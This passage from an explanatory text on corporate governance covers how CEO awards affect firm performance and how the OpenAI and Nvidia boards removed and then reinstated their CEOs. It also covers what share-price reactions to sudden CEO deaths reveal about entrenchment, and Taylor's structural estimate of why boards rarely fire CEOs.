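Pham, Merkoulova and Veld (2023), in *Award-winning CEOs and corporate innovation*, tested this idea by separating media awards from other awards. They applied a similar matching method to 343 CEOs of S&P 1500 companies who won media awards between 1993 and 2015, and to 248 who won other awards, such as the US government's National Medal of Technology and Innovation. Both kinds of award should raise a CEO's status, but media awards should attract more attention. Google searches stayed unusually high for four weeks after a media award and for one week after other awards, and only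 media awards led more financial analysts to follow the company.

Companies whose CEOs had won media awards produced about as many patents as their matches. After the other awards, companies produced 38.8 percent more patents than their matches in the second year and 48.1 percent more in the third. Pham and colleagues conclude that status helps a company innovate, and that publicity cancels the benefit by distracting the CEO and adding pressure for quick results. Their results are evidence against the view that status always makes CEOs complacent. But organizations that give technology medals may be good at spotting companies whose best inventions are still to come, and matching on the previous year's patents would not fully correct for that.

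Overconfidence is harder to test because the award studies did not measure it. Wade and colleagues could not rule it out. They cite a 1997 study by Hayward and Hambrick, which found that CEOs who had recently received media praise paid higher premiums for acquisitions and that their shareholders lost more on these deals. An overconfident CEO might also accept outside commitments, believing the company will not suffer. A seat on another company's board would then be a sign of both overconfidence and distraction.

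Weaker oversight should let winners get higher pay, more outside work and more freedom in their accounting, and Malmendier and Tate found all three. But each could have another cause. For example, a board may raise a winner's pay because other companies now want to hire the CEO.

Competitors may cause part of the decline. In a 2016 study that Pham and colleagues describe, Ammann and others found that award winners' competitors took more risks and innovated more after the award, and that their shares did well. A winner's company could then fall behind even if its CEO and board had not changed at all.

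The evidence separates the effects of an award from regression to the mean fairly well, and it shows that the harm depends on governance. It cannot separate the effects of distraction from those of overconfidence. It also cannot show whether boards relaxed their oversight after the award or had never exercised much, which would require measuring oversight at the same companies before and after.

### Awards that seem to help

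Some recent studies found that awards from employees had good effects. The job-review website Glassdoor has ranked CEOs by their employees' approval since 2013. *Top CEO Awards and Firm Profitability*, a master's thesis by Mohebbi (2023), matched the winners' companies with similar ones in the same industry and found that the winners' companies had a 1.6 percent higher return on assets in the years after the award. According to Mohebbi, Barnes and Cheng (2022) found that company value and share returns also rose after Glassdoor awards.

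These results need not contradict Malmendier and Tate's. A CEO who wants to keep a high approval rating must keep employees satisfied, which may be good for the company, whereas a CEO who wants to stay in the magazines may gain more from writing a book. Employees may also know that a company is improving before its profits rise, so the award might predict higher profits without causing them. The gains were larger at companies with better governance scores, which fits the earlier finding that a company's performance after an award depends on its governance.

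Newer evidence on media awards is less favorable. Li and colleagues (2022), also summarized by Mohebbi, found that CEOs became more likely to commit financial misconduct after the media named them among the best business leaders.

### Fame and the risk of dismissal

Boards may dismiss celebrated CEOs less often because those CEOs are better. Timothy Hubbard and Cole Short judged CEOs of S&P 500 companies by their results, accounting for the performance they inherited and the period in which they served (described in Roddel, 2023, *Boards of directors and the media generally 'get it right'*). Higher-performing CEOs earned more, won more media awards and were less likely to be fired. Company performance can still decline after an award. In the numerical example above, every winner was skilled, yet the winners' companies did worse the next year than those of equally skilled CEOs without an award.

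Taking credit for success can also make a CEO easier to dismiss later. *Be careful what you wish for* tracked media interviews with CEOs and financial analysts around quarterly earnings announcements. When CEOs had credited their own strategies for good results, analysts tended to blame those strategies once results turned bad. The analysts' criticism gave boards a respectable reason to doubt the CEO and made dismissal more likely. A reputation for personal success may therefore protect a CEO best when results are good and the board has little reason to dismiss anyone.

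## When a board removes a star and takes them back

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back four days later. Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation on November 12, 2026, and it lasted 11 days. Both were among the most celebrated executives in technology, and neither lost the job over poor financial results. Both boards had the legal power to keep their CEO out, but people outside the boardroom had enough influence to bring him back.

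### OpenAI, November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's directors were unusually free to act. A nonprofit controlled the company, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. The six directors were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

- **November 17:** Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim CEO and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman quit the same day.
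- **November 19:** Talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.
- **November 20:** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter stated that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever.
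- **November 21:** OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of Salesforce, joined as chair along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not regain his own board seat until March 2024.

The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not make anyone work there. An employee who quit alone would have given up valuable shares and changed nothing. Microsoft's offer let nearly the whole staff threaten to leave together without giving up much. The employees and Microsoft had power that the board lacked, and each would have had less without the other.

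The signatures are an imperfect measure of how highly the staff rated Altman, because employees also had a financial reason to sign. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk.

The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had not warned key stakeholders, conducted a full inquiry, or expected the decision to destabilize the company. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence.

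Sutskever testified about the planning in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and much of its material came from Murati. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and waited until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. His account is direct evidence that friendly directors can delay a dismissal, which researchers can usually only infer from statistics. Sutskever also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

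Toner said in a 2024 interview that the directors kept their plan secret because they feared Altman would undermine them if he found out. But secrecy also kept them from sounding out the staff, winning over Microsoft or finding a successor who would stay. A board that suspects its CEO of misleading it may be unable to prepare properly for a removal without alerting the CEO.

### Nvidia, November 2026

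Huang co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia and had run it for 33 years. He owned only about 3.5 percent of the shares, so he could not outvote other shareholders. Hanson reports in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 25 had doubled from a year earlier to a record $115.8 billion.

- **November 11:** The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the board was preparing to oust Huang over two extramarital affairs, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang after extramarital affairs* (2026). US officials suspect one of the women of spying for China, which Beijing denies.
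- **November 12:** Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, CEO and director. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim CEO.
- **November 17:** Huang offered to return. Hours later the chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts that the board did not intend to reinstate him.
- **November 22:** The directors voted unanimously to bring Huang back, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*. They announced it the next morning.

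Huang's exit was formally a resignation, and Jones called it voluntary. Parrino's rule would also count it as voluntary, because Huang was 63, if not for the *Journal*'s report. Based on that report, the board would probably have dismissed him if he had refused to go. Either way, the board had full power to refuse to take him back, and it had publicly refused six days before the announcement.

### What the share price showed

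| Date | News that day | Closing price | Change on the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 12 | Resignation announced | $166.19 | −4.3% |
| November 20 | Report of an accounting investigation | about $125.50 | about −14% |
| November 23 | Reinstatement announced | about $165 | +31.5% |

The first figure comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026), which also reports that the shares fell as much as 14 percent at the open. Almazora's *Back by popular demand* (2026) gives the November 20 price and links that day's fall to a report that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounts. The November 23 rise added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's value, the largest one-day gain on record for any company, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026).

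The 31.5 percent does not measure the value of having Huang in charge. His return only brought the shares back to about where they had closed on the day he left, when they had fallen 4.3 percent on his departure. Most of the fall came later and had several causes. The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) also mentions worries about the debt behind AI investment and about political scrutiny after the midterm elections. The rise on November 23 also followed two pieces of news, that Huang was back and that the White House firmly supported the company. The 4.3 percent does not measure his value either, since the scandal was already public and some investors may have expected him to leave, or to return.

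Even so, the shares had fallen by about a quarter between November 12 and November 20, and whatever the causes, many people blamed the directors.

### Who pressed the board

In announcing Huang's return, Nvidia said that its directors had held a series of meetings with him and were satisfied with his candor and ability to lead. It also said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk.

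Investors and employees had both campaigned for Huang's return. Almazora reports that two shareholders, Altimeter Capital and Atreides Management, asked the board to keep his return open. The advisory firm Methuselah Advisors called the separation an "extraordinary failure of corporate stewardship". An open letter had gathered more than 206,000 signatures, including over 10,000 from people who identified themselves as Nvidia employees. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in early 2025 and has probably grown since, so even if every claim was genuine, well under a third of the staff signed. The signers asked for Huang's return, whereas OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave and had jobs available elsewhere.

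The government's involvement was much more unusual. President Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the directors and "convinced them" (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*). Vice President JD Vance, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also helped persuade the board. The news site Semafor, citing an unnamed source, reported that Trump had dialed into a board meeting. Trump declined to confirm this (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*), but a White House spokesman said he was "totally involved".

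The government's assurance that Huang was safe to reinstate probably removed one obstacle, while pressure and the falling share price explain much of the rest of the directors' reversal. The directors may have had doubts about Huang that only the government could settle, and Trump said that they had asked for such an assurance. But Jones had given a different reason for the resignation, "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", and no official could vouch for Huang's conduct. The directors' own investigation was also still under way when they voted.

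The government had leverage even if no one made a threat. It controls exports of Nvidia's chips to China, and several federal bodies were investigating matters connected to the company. Directors who refused the president would have had to consider how their refusal might affect the exports and the investigations. Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, calls this kind of intervention "Presidentialism". The Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026) explains that the pattern is clearest when CEOs shield themselves from their boards by building close ties to Trump.

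The board also lacked a successor. It had hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles only after Huang left. Kress was a candidate, but *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some people doubted she could match Huang's technical ability. The board was therefore comparing a proven founder with an unknown person who might take months to find.

### Removals that held

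Most star CEOs who lose their jobs do not get them back. The removals of Travis Kalanick at Uber, Adam Neumann at WeWork and Laurent Freixe at Nestlé show what the boards of OpenAI and Nvidia lacked.

Kalanick, Uber's co-founder, resigned in June 2017 after scandals over the company's culture and conduct. Five major investors, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, had demanded that he go. More than 1,000 employees, less than a tenth of the workforce, signed a petition for his return. Uber had no successor ready, and a committee of executives ran it for about two months until Dara Khosrowshahi took over. Kalanick still had a board seat and a large block of votes, and in August his co-founder Garrett Camp had to assure employees that Kalanick was not coming back.

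Neumann had enough votes at WeWork, the office-rental company he co-founded, to replace the whole board. He still stepped down in September 2019, after investors balked at the company's planned share sale. His votes protected him from the board, but WeWork was losing huge sums and needed new money, and its largest investor, SoftBank, wanted him out. Two WeWork executives replaced him immediately. SoftBank then agreed to a rescue that included a very generous exit package for Neumann.

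Nestlé dismissed Freixe in September 2025 after an investigation found that he had hidden a romantic relationship with a subordinate. The board named Philipp Navratil, the head of its Nespresso business, as his successor the same day. Freixe had been CEO for only a year, during which the shares had fallen, and nobody campaigned for his return.

None of the three is closely comparable to Huang, because Uber and WeWork were burning cash and Freixe was not a star. A better comparison is Steve Easterbrook of McDonald's, whom Madhani and Rugaber list among CEOs forced out over relationships. The share price had roughly doubled under Easterbrook when the board fired him in November 2019. The board immediately promoted Chris Kempczinski and did not bring Easterbrook back. On the first trading day after the firing, the shares fell by about 3 percent, not much less than Nvidia's did when Huang left.

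| CEO | Replacement | Staff campaign for return | Main outside investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | Two interim CEOs in three days | Over 90% threatened to leave | Microsoft offered him and the staff jobs |
| Huang | Interim CEO, search under way | Over 10,000 self-identified employees signed | Some asked for his return |
| Kalanick | None for two months | Under 10% signed | Demanded his exit |
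| Neumann | Two insiders at once | None of note | Wanted him out |
| Freixe | Insider at once | None of note | No campaign for him |
| Easterbrook | Insider at once | None of note | No campaign for him |

Having a successor ready clearly helps a board make a removal last, but Uber's board managed without one. Intel and BP each made their chief financial officer interim CEO after losing a CEO over a relationship, much as Nvidia did, and neither took the old CEO back. Employee support is not decisive by itself either, since Kalanick had it at Uber and was not reinstated. The main investors' position fits the outcomes best, since no removal in the table lasted when they openly opposed it.

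Six famous cases cannot prove a rule, and the other differences between them partly explain investors' views. Investors had good reason to want Neumann gone and to think Huang would be hard to replace. Founders may also differ from other CEOs, since staff and investors often joined the company because of the founder's reputation.

### What allies add to a chief executive's bargaining power

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a CEO's leverage depends on how much better the CEO seems than a replacement. Allies can give a CEO leverage that doesn't depend on this comparison. In Fisman and colleagues' model, when shareholders want the CEO to stay, the board fires the CEO only if q < −S − C, where q is the CEO's quality and S is pressure from shareholders. This rule can illustrate the effect of allies if we extend S to include pressure from employees and politicians. With C equal to 1 and no outside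 pressure, the board fires any CEO whose quality is below −1. If allies raise S to 3 and CEO quality stays the same, the board fires only those below −4.

Some threats from a CEO's allies would do real harm to the company if carried out. If 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had left, the company would have been ruined, so reinstating Altman may have been the right choice even for directors who were certain he should go. A president's displeasure is harder to classify. It harms the company if it would lead to the loss of export licenses, but if it merely frightens the directors, it protects the CEO at shareholders' expense.

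The two CEOs came back on different terms. Altman's supporters got a new board, as the bargaining model would predict for a CEO in such a strong position. At Nvidia, Jones remained as chair, the investigation continued, and the company kept a new committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and national security. Formally, Huang returned to closer oversight than before. But anyone who wants to protect him in future knows that the directors refused to reinstate him and then backed down.

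## What sudden deaths show about a chief executive's value

Jensen Huang's resignation and reinstatement at Nvidia in November 2026 came with other news, so the share price could not show how much he was worth to the company. Most CEO departures have the same problem. Boards tend to replace a CEO when the company is in trouble or about to change direction, so later results reflect the trouble, the new plan and the change of leader together. Nobody chooses when a CEO dies in a car accident, so economists have used sudden deaths to estimate what CEOs were worth to shareholders and whether some had stayed too long.

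The timing of these deaths seems close to random. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found no poor share returns in the two years before sudden deaths, which might have suggested that the stress of a failing company killed the CEO. They excluded ten suicides because these might also have resulted from that stress.

### How an event study works

The usual method is an event study, which measures the effect of news by the change in a company's share price when the news comes out. MacKinlay (1997) explains that the method assumes a rational market, in which prices reflect the news immediately. Researchers first find the day on which investors learned of the event. Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise measuring returns over as short a period as possible, since a longer one lets in unrelated news. The researchers then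 subtract the return they would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a company's shares usually move by 1.2 percent when the market moves by 1 percent. On the day the company announces its CEO's death, the market falls by 1 percent and the shares fall by 3 percent. The expected return is −1.2 percent, so the abnormal return is −1.8 percent. The next day the market is flat and the shares rise by 0.5 percent. The cumulative abnormal return over the two days is −1.3 percent, or a loss of $26 million for a company worth $2 billion.

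### What the price change measures

The price change does not measure the CEO's whole contribution, because investors expect someone else to take over. It measures how the CEO compared with the expected successor, after allowing for pay and the disruption of a sudden change:

change in value = (successor's contribution − late CEO's contribution) + pay saved − disruption

For example, investors in a $1 billion company might expect the CEO to add $100 million to its value over the rest of their tenure and a successor to add $80 million. If the successor would be paid $5 million less and the disruption would cost $10 million, the CEO's sudden death would lower the company's value by $25 million, and its shares would fall by 2.5 percent. If the successor would add $120 million instead, the shares would rise by 1.5 percent. A company with an excellent deputy could lose a brilliant CEO and see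 almost no change in its share price.

If boards always employed the best person available at a fair price, a CEO's death could never raise the share price. Jenter and colleagues therefore read a rise as a sign that the CEO was a poor match for the company or was overpaid. But a board could still reasonably keep a CEO who was only slightly worse than the likely successor, because a dismissal, unlike a death, may require severance pay and a fight.

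### Small averages and large individual effects

*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985), the first well-known study, covered 53 senior executives. Share prices hardly changed on average, but individual changes varied more than usual. Prices rose by 3.5 percent after the deaths of founder CEOs and fell by 1.16 percent after those of other CEOs, according to *What death can tell* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2014).

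Later studies with more deaths found the same pattern. Jenter and colleagues identified 152 sudden deaths of CEOs at listed US companies between 1980 and 2012. The average abnormal return was −1.0 percent over the four trading days around the announcement, which is not statistically different from zero. But a tenth of the companies lost at least 13 percent, and another tenth gained at least 11 percent. In an ordinary four-day period shortly before the deaths, a tenth lost at least 6.1 percent and a tenth gained at least 6.4 percent.

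Nguyen and Nielsen studied 149 sudden deaths between 1991 and 2008, 81 of them of CEOs, and found that 42 percent of the share price reactions were positive. They concluded that the executives whose deaths raised the share price appeared to have been paid more than they contributed. That conclusion is too strong, because share prices move for many other reasons. The ordinary four-day movements that Jenter and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With that much noise, about 42 percent of reactions would be positive even if every death lowered the company's value by 1 percent. The unusually wide spread of reactions and the differences between types of CEO are better evidence that some deaths help shareholders.

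### Have chief executives become more important?

Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, studied 240 unexpected CEO deaths between 1950 and 2009. They measured the average size of the share price change, up or down, from the day of the death to three trading days later, and did the same for the deaths of board chairs who were not CEOs.

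| Period | CEO died unexpectedly | Chair who was not CEO died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950–1969 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| 1970–1989 | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1990–2009 | 7.9% | 4.3% |

Quigley and colleagues conclude that shareholders have come to see CEOs as more important, for good and for ill. The trend remained after they controlled for company revenue, industry and the CEO's age and tenure. However, they did not subtract each company's ordinary price movements, so some of the increase could come from shares becoming more volatile. This seems to have happened in the earlier decades, when reactions to CEO deaths and chair deaths both grew by about 2 percentage points. The two diverged only after 1990, when reactions to CEO deaths grew but reactions to chair deaths did not.

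If CEOs do matter more than they used to, boards have more to gain from replacing a bad one but also more to lose from replacing a good one, so the increase alone is weak evidence on whether boards should dismiss CEOs more often.

### Old and long-serving chief executives

Jenter and colleagues found that the price reaction depended heavily on the CEO's age and tenure and on the size of the company.

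| Group | Average four-day abnormal return |
| --- | --- |
| CEOs under 59 | −3.4% |
| CEOs over 65 | +4.4% |
| Founders under 59 | −5.9% |
| Founders over 65 | +7.0% |
| CEOs with less than 8 years in the job | −3.8% |
| CEOs with more than 18 years in the job | +2.1% |
| Smallest third of companies | −6.7% |
| Largest third of companies | +1.6% (not significant) |

Age and tenure seem to matter together. Among CEOs older than the median of 62, share prices rose by 3.7 percent after a sudden death if the CEO had also served longer than the median of 14 years, but fell by 0.5 percent if not, controlling for other features of the CEO and company. Jenter and colleagues suggest that many older CEOs are no longer the best choice, and that those with long tenures or founder status are hard to remove. By this reasoning, an older CEO without such protection would still be in office only if they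 were adding value.

A gain of 4.4 percent is large for CEOs over 65, many of whom would have retired within a few years. Lower pay for the successor cannot explain it. In the 48 cases where Jenter and colleagues could compare pay, successors earned more on average than the CEOs who had died, and the yearly difference was only about 0.05 percent of the company's market value. Hope for a takeover that the late CEO had been blocking is also an unlikely explanation, because the companies were no more likely than similar ones to be acquired in the following three years.

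The losses at small companies probably reflect both the CEO's wider influence there and the shortage of internal successors. Large companies did not lose value on average, which is some evidence against the idea that their boards keep CEOs because nobody else could do the job.

### Why this looks like entrenchment

In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, powerful CEOs are the ones who seem hardest to replace, so shareholders should lose more when a powerful CEO dies than when a weak one does.

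Graham and colleagues found the opposite when they examined 336 CEO departures caused by death or ill health between 1950 and 2011. They counted a CEO as powerful if they had an unusually long tenure, also chaired the board, or had founded the company. On each measure, abnormal returns were about 3 percentage points higher when the departing CEO was powerful. Among the 151 sudden deaths, the difference remained significant for long tenure and founder status, but for CEOs who also chaired the board it was 2 points and not significant.

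Shareholders seem to have valued these powerful CEOs less, relative to a successor, than their position would suggest, as we would expect if the CEOs were entrenched. A CEO who was once the best person for the job may have gained allies, a friendly board and the role of chair, and kept them after a better candidate became available. Hermalin and Weisbach's formal model rules this out by holding ability fixed, but if ability changes over time, a CEO can remain powerful after the performance that earned that power has declined.

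*Entrenchment, governance, and the stock price reaction to sudden executive deaths* (Salas, 2010) supports this account. Age and tenure separately were only weakly related to the price reaction. But when a senior executive who died had served for more than ten years and the company's shares had done worse than expected over the last three years, the share price rose by 6.8 percent. A board that responded to poor results would already have replaced many of these executives. However, the estimate rests on only some of the deaths in the study, since it applies to one combination of traits.

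Graham and colleagues also offer more innocent explanations. A board may have promised a CEO a secure job and high pay in return for earlier hard work. When the CEO dies, the company no longer has to keep that promise and its shares rise, even if the promise was good for shareholders when the board made it. This could explain part of the 3-point difference, but it does not easily explain why the gains in Salas's study were largest after poor results, when a reward for good work should be smaller.

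The evidence on founders and chairs is weaker than the evidence on age and tenure. Jenter and colleagues found almost identical average reactions to the deaths of founders and other CEOs. They found reactions 4 points more favorable when the CEO had also chaired the board, but the difference was no longer significant after they controlled for age, tenure and company size. Graham and colleagues used historical manuals that did not list CEOs' ages, so some of the effect they attribute to power may be due to age.

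### How much of the gain executives keep

A CEO can be very valuable to a company but add little for its shareholders if the CEO's pay takes most of the benefit. Nguyen and Nielsen estimated the split by comparing share price reactions to sudden deaths with abnormal pay, meaning pay above the norm for a company of that size and industry. They added up this extra pay over the years the executive would probably have stayed.

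For each extra dollar of abnormal pay, the company lost about 41 cents more in value when the executive died. This implies that executives kept 71 percent of the extra value they produced over a replacement, or $1 of every $1.41. For CEOs alone, the estimate was 65 percent, with a margin of error from 52 to 85 percent.

A poor match between CEO and company is more likely than overpayment to be the main reason for the positive reactions. In their data, CEOs whose deaths raised the share price had expected abnormal pay worth only 0.5 percent of company value, compared with 2.4 percent for those whose deaths lowered it.

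Independent directors seem to be valuable too. Share prices fell by an average of 0.85 percent after an independent director died suddenly, according to an earlier study of deaths between 1994 and 2007 that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in the blog post *Rah Firm Board Outsiders*. That is close to the average fall after a CEO's death, but the CEO average combines large gains and losses that cancel out.

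### Were investors right?

Investors may misjudge CEOs, for instance by believing a flattering magazine profile, or may trade on what they expect other investors to think. Jenter and colleagues checked the price reactions against what happened next, comparing each company with a similar one whose CEO had not died.

Average profitability hardly changed in the two years after a chief executive's sudden death, but the changes varied more than at comparison companies. Profitability fell in the third of companies whose share prices reacted worst to the death and rose in the third whose prices reacted best. Within three years, the failure rate was 8.5 percentage points higher in the worst third than at similar companies, and 5.7 points lower in the best third. The 14.2-point difference between the two groups narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

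Investors therefore seem to have had some knowledge of which CEOs were good, though other news from the same few days could explain part of the link. They may have been wrong about small companies, where share prices fell sharply after a CEO's death, but two years later profits had not fallen as the price drop implied.

### Evidence from hospital stays

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, used company accounts rather than share prices. They linked CEOs' hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012, which INSEAD (2020) describes as small and medium-sized. This let them compare a company's results when its CEO was ill with its results in other years under the same CEO.

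A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay lowered operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 percent of its average level. Investment also fell, and financial distress became more likely. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital. A ten-day stay can matter this much because people miss work for much longer than they are in hospital. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who were never admitted.

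Poor results might have made the CEOs ill, or CEOs might have put off treatment until business was slow. Bennedsen and colleagues found similar effects when they looked only at illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, or only at the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment.

This is good evidence that CEOs affect profits, at least in smaller companies, but much weaker evidence that they are hard to replace. A company whose CEO is away for a month has nobody permanently in charge, and it would probably suffer even if a better candidate were available. A board considering a dismissal needs to know how changing to a successor would affect the company, which can be estimated from deaths, while hospital stays only show the effect of a CEO's absence.

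### Who dies in office

Jenter and colleagues found fewer than five sudden CEO deaths a year. Dividing them by age, tenure and founder status leaves very small groups. One group, founders who were old but had not served long, has only four CEOs. Even with all their information about the CEO and the company, they could explain at most 35 percent of the variation in stock price reactions. A board could not use these averages to decide whether to replace its own 68-year-old CEO.

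CEOs who die in office also differ from most other CEOs. In Jenter and colleagues' sample of 449 sudden and gradual deaths, the average CEO was 62 and had served for 17 years, and 40 percent were founders. Half of the companies had assets of less than $92 million, making them far smaller than S&P 500 companies. Old CEOs who have served for decades are the most likely to be entrenched, so the studies probably overstate how common entrenchment is among CEOs in general.

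Gradual deaths also suggest that boards can be slow to act. In 80 cases, Jenter and colleagues could identify when the company or the press first reported the CEO's illness. Share prices rose by an average of 2 percent when the company later announced that the CEO had died or left. Investors may have been relieved that the uncertainty was over, but the board had known of the illness for about six months on average and could have ended it sooner.

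## Estimating what stops boards from firing

Sudden deaths suggest that some companies keep their CEO too long, but they don't show how many CEOs boards should fire in an ordinary year or why boards hold back. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) studied both questions using structural estimation, which Celentano later used to measure boards' bargaining power. Taylor concluded that boards act as if firing a CEO costs shareholders several times what it really does.

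### Why 2 percent needs a benchmark

A firing rate of about 2 percent a year is not enough to tell whether boards fire too few CEOs, because the best rate depends on how much CEOs differ and how much it costs to replace one. Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, that people outside finance tend to assume boards fire too few.

Taylor estimates that replacing a CEO costs 1.3 percent of a company's assets, and that CEOs' abilities have a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points of yearly profit relative to assets. By these estimates, a CEO two standard deviations below average costs the company 4.8 percent of its assets a year, so replacing them with an average CEO pays for itself in about three months. If the standard deviation were only 0.1 points, it would take six and a half years. Boards would then seldom have a good reason to fire anyone, and firing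 2 percent of CEOs a year might be too much.

### A board that learns, then decides

In Taylor's model, each CEO has a fixed ability, α, which is the profitability (relative to the industry) that the company moves toward under that CEO. Nobody can observe α directly. Profitability in year t is

yₜ = φα + (1 − φ)yₜ₋₁ + luck

where φ, between 0 and 1, is the speed at which profits adjust. By removing what carried over from the previous year, the board gets a noisy reading of the CEO's ability:

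reading = (yₜ − (1 − φ)yₜ₋₁) / φ

If φ is 0.5 and profitability falls from 4 points above the industry to 1 point above, the reading is (1 − 2) / 0.5, or −2, which suggests a poor CEO even though the company is still more profitable than its industry.

The board also receives an "additional signal" about things such as how the CEO spends time, changes in market share and projects that do not yet earn anything. It combines both sources with its earlier estimate, as in Hermalin's model. Taylor found that profits predict firings poorly and argues this is reasonable, because profits are noisy and directors have other information.

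The board then keeps the CEO or hires a new one of unknown ability. In a simplified version of the decision, it fires the CEO if

estimated ability < −(R + E) / L

Here ability is relative to the expected successor, R is the real replacement cost, E is the entrenchment cost, and L is the number of years the CEO would otherwise stay. If L is 5, R is 1.3 percent of assets and E is zero, the board fires any CEO whose estimated ability is below −0.26. Raising E to 4.6 lowers the cutoff to −1.18. Shareholders would want to replace the CEOs between those two cutoffs, but the board keeps them. In the full model, the cutoff also changes with tenure, and a new CEO is worth slightly more than an average one because the board can also fire a new CEO who disappoints.

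### What identifies each cost

Researchers cannot observe directors' reluctance to fire a CEO, so they choose trial values for it and the model's other unknown quantities, simulate thousands of companies, and adjust the values until the simulated companies resemble real ones. In *Essays in Empirical Finance*, von Drathen extended Taylor's model to include share prices and explained which features of the data determine each estimate. The table leaves out the share-price evidence.

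| Quantity | Evidence in the data |
| --- | --- |
| Luck | How much profits vary under the same CEO |
| Spread of ability | How much average profits differ between CEOs, after allowing for luck |
| Precision of the board's private information | How early boards fire CEOs, and how sharply profits fall before a firing and recover afterward |
| Real replacement cost | The drop in profits in the period of the firing |
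| Total cost that boards act on | How often boards fire CEOs at each stage of tenure |
| Entrenchment cost | The total cost minus the real cost |

To count firings, Taylor took CEO departures between 1970 and 2006 from *Forbes*'s annual pay lists and classified them from *Wall Street Journal* reports, using criteria similar to Parrino's.

### Taylor's results

Boards behaved as if firing the CEO cost about $1.3 billion. About $300 million of this was a real cost to the company, including severance, search fees and disruption, and the remaining $1 billion was entrenchment. The model predicts that without the entrenchment cost, boards would fire 13 percent of CEOs a year instead of 2 percent. In the S&P 500, that would mean about 65 firings a year instead of 10.

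Shareholder value would get a one-time increase of only 3 percent. The gain is small partly because bad CEOs would still do damage before their boards recognized them. Companies would also pay the replacement cost of 1.3 percent of assets per firing more often, adding 0.14 percent of assets a year. And because boards already fire the worst CEOs, most of the additional firings would remove people who were, in Taylor's words, "bad but not horrible".

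The paper's abstract gives a much lower figure for the perceived cost, "at least $200 million". This is compatible with the $1.3 billion estimate because it is a minimum. The dollar amount also depends on company size, since the model measures costs as a share of assets. Von Drathen gives Taylor's real and entrenchment costs as 1.3 and 4.6 percent of assets, or 5.9 percent in total. That is $1.3 billion for a company with $22 billion in assets, but $200 million for one with $3.4 billion. Percentages are therefore a better basis for comparing studies.

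Entrenchment varied with company size. In the larger half of the S&P 500, the estimated cost was close to zero and even slightly negative, which would mean those boards fired CEOs a little too readily. Taylor suggests that directors of large companies are more visible and care more about their public reputations. The $1 billion figure is therefore misleading, because a company with $22 billion in assets was probably in the larger half of the sample, where boards showed almost no entrenchment.

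CEOs were also less entrenched from 1990 to 2006 than in the 1970s and 1980s, which Taylor attributes partly to shareholder activism. The main estimate combines both periods.

### How slowly boards learn

Lyman fitted a related model to the 1994–2019 data and again found a large gap between the real and perceived costs. Replacing a CEO cost 0.7 percent of assets, but boards acted as if firing one cost 4.4 percent. For the median company, with $2.2 billion in assets, those costs are about $15 million and $98 million.

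Lyman also estimated how quickly boards learn. The standard deviation of CEO ability was 2.1 percentage points of yearly profitability, and that of luck was 6.7 points. If a board learns only from profits, the share of its initial uncertainty (measured as variance) that remains after t years is

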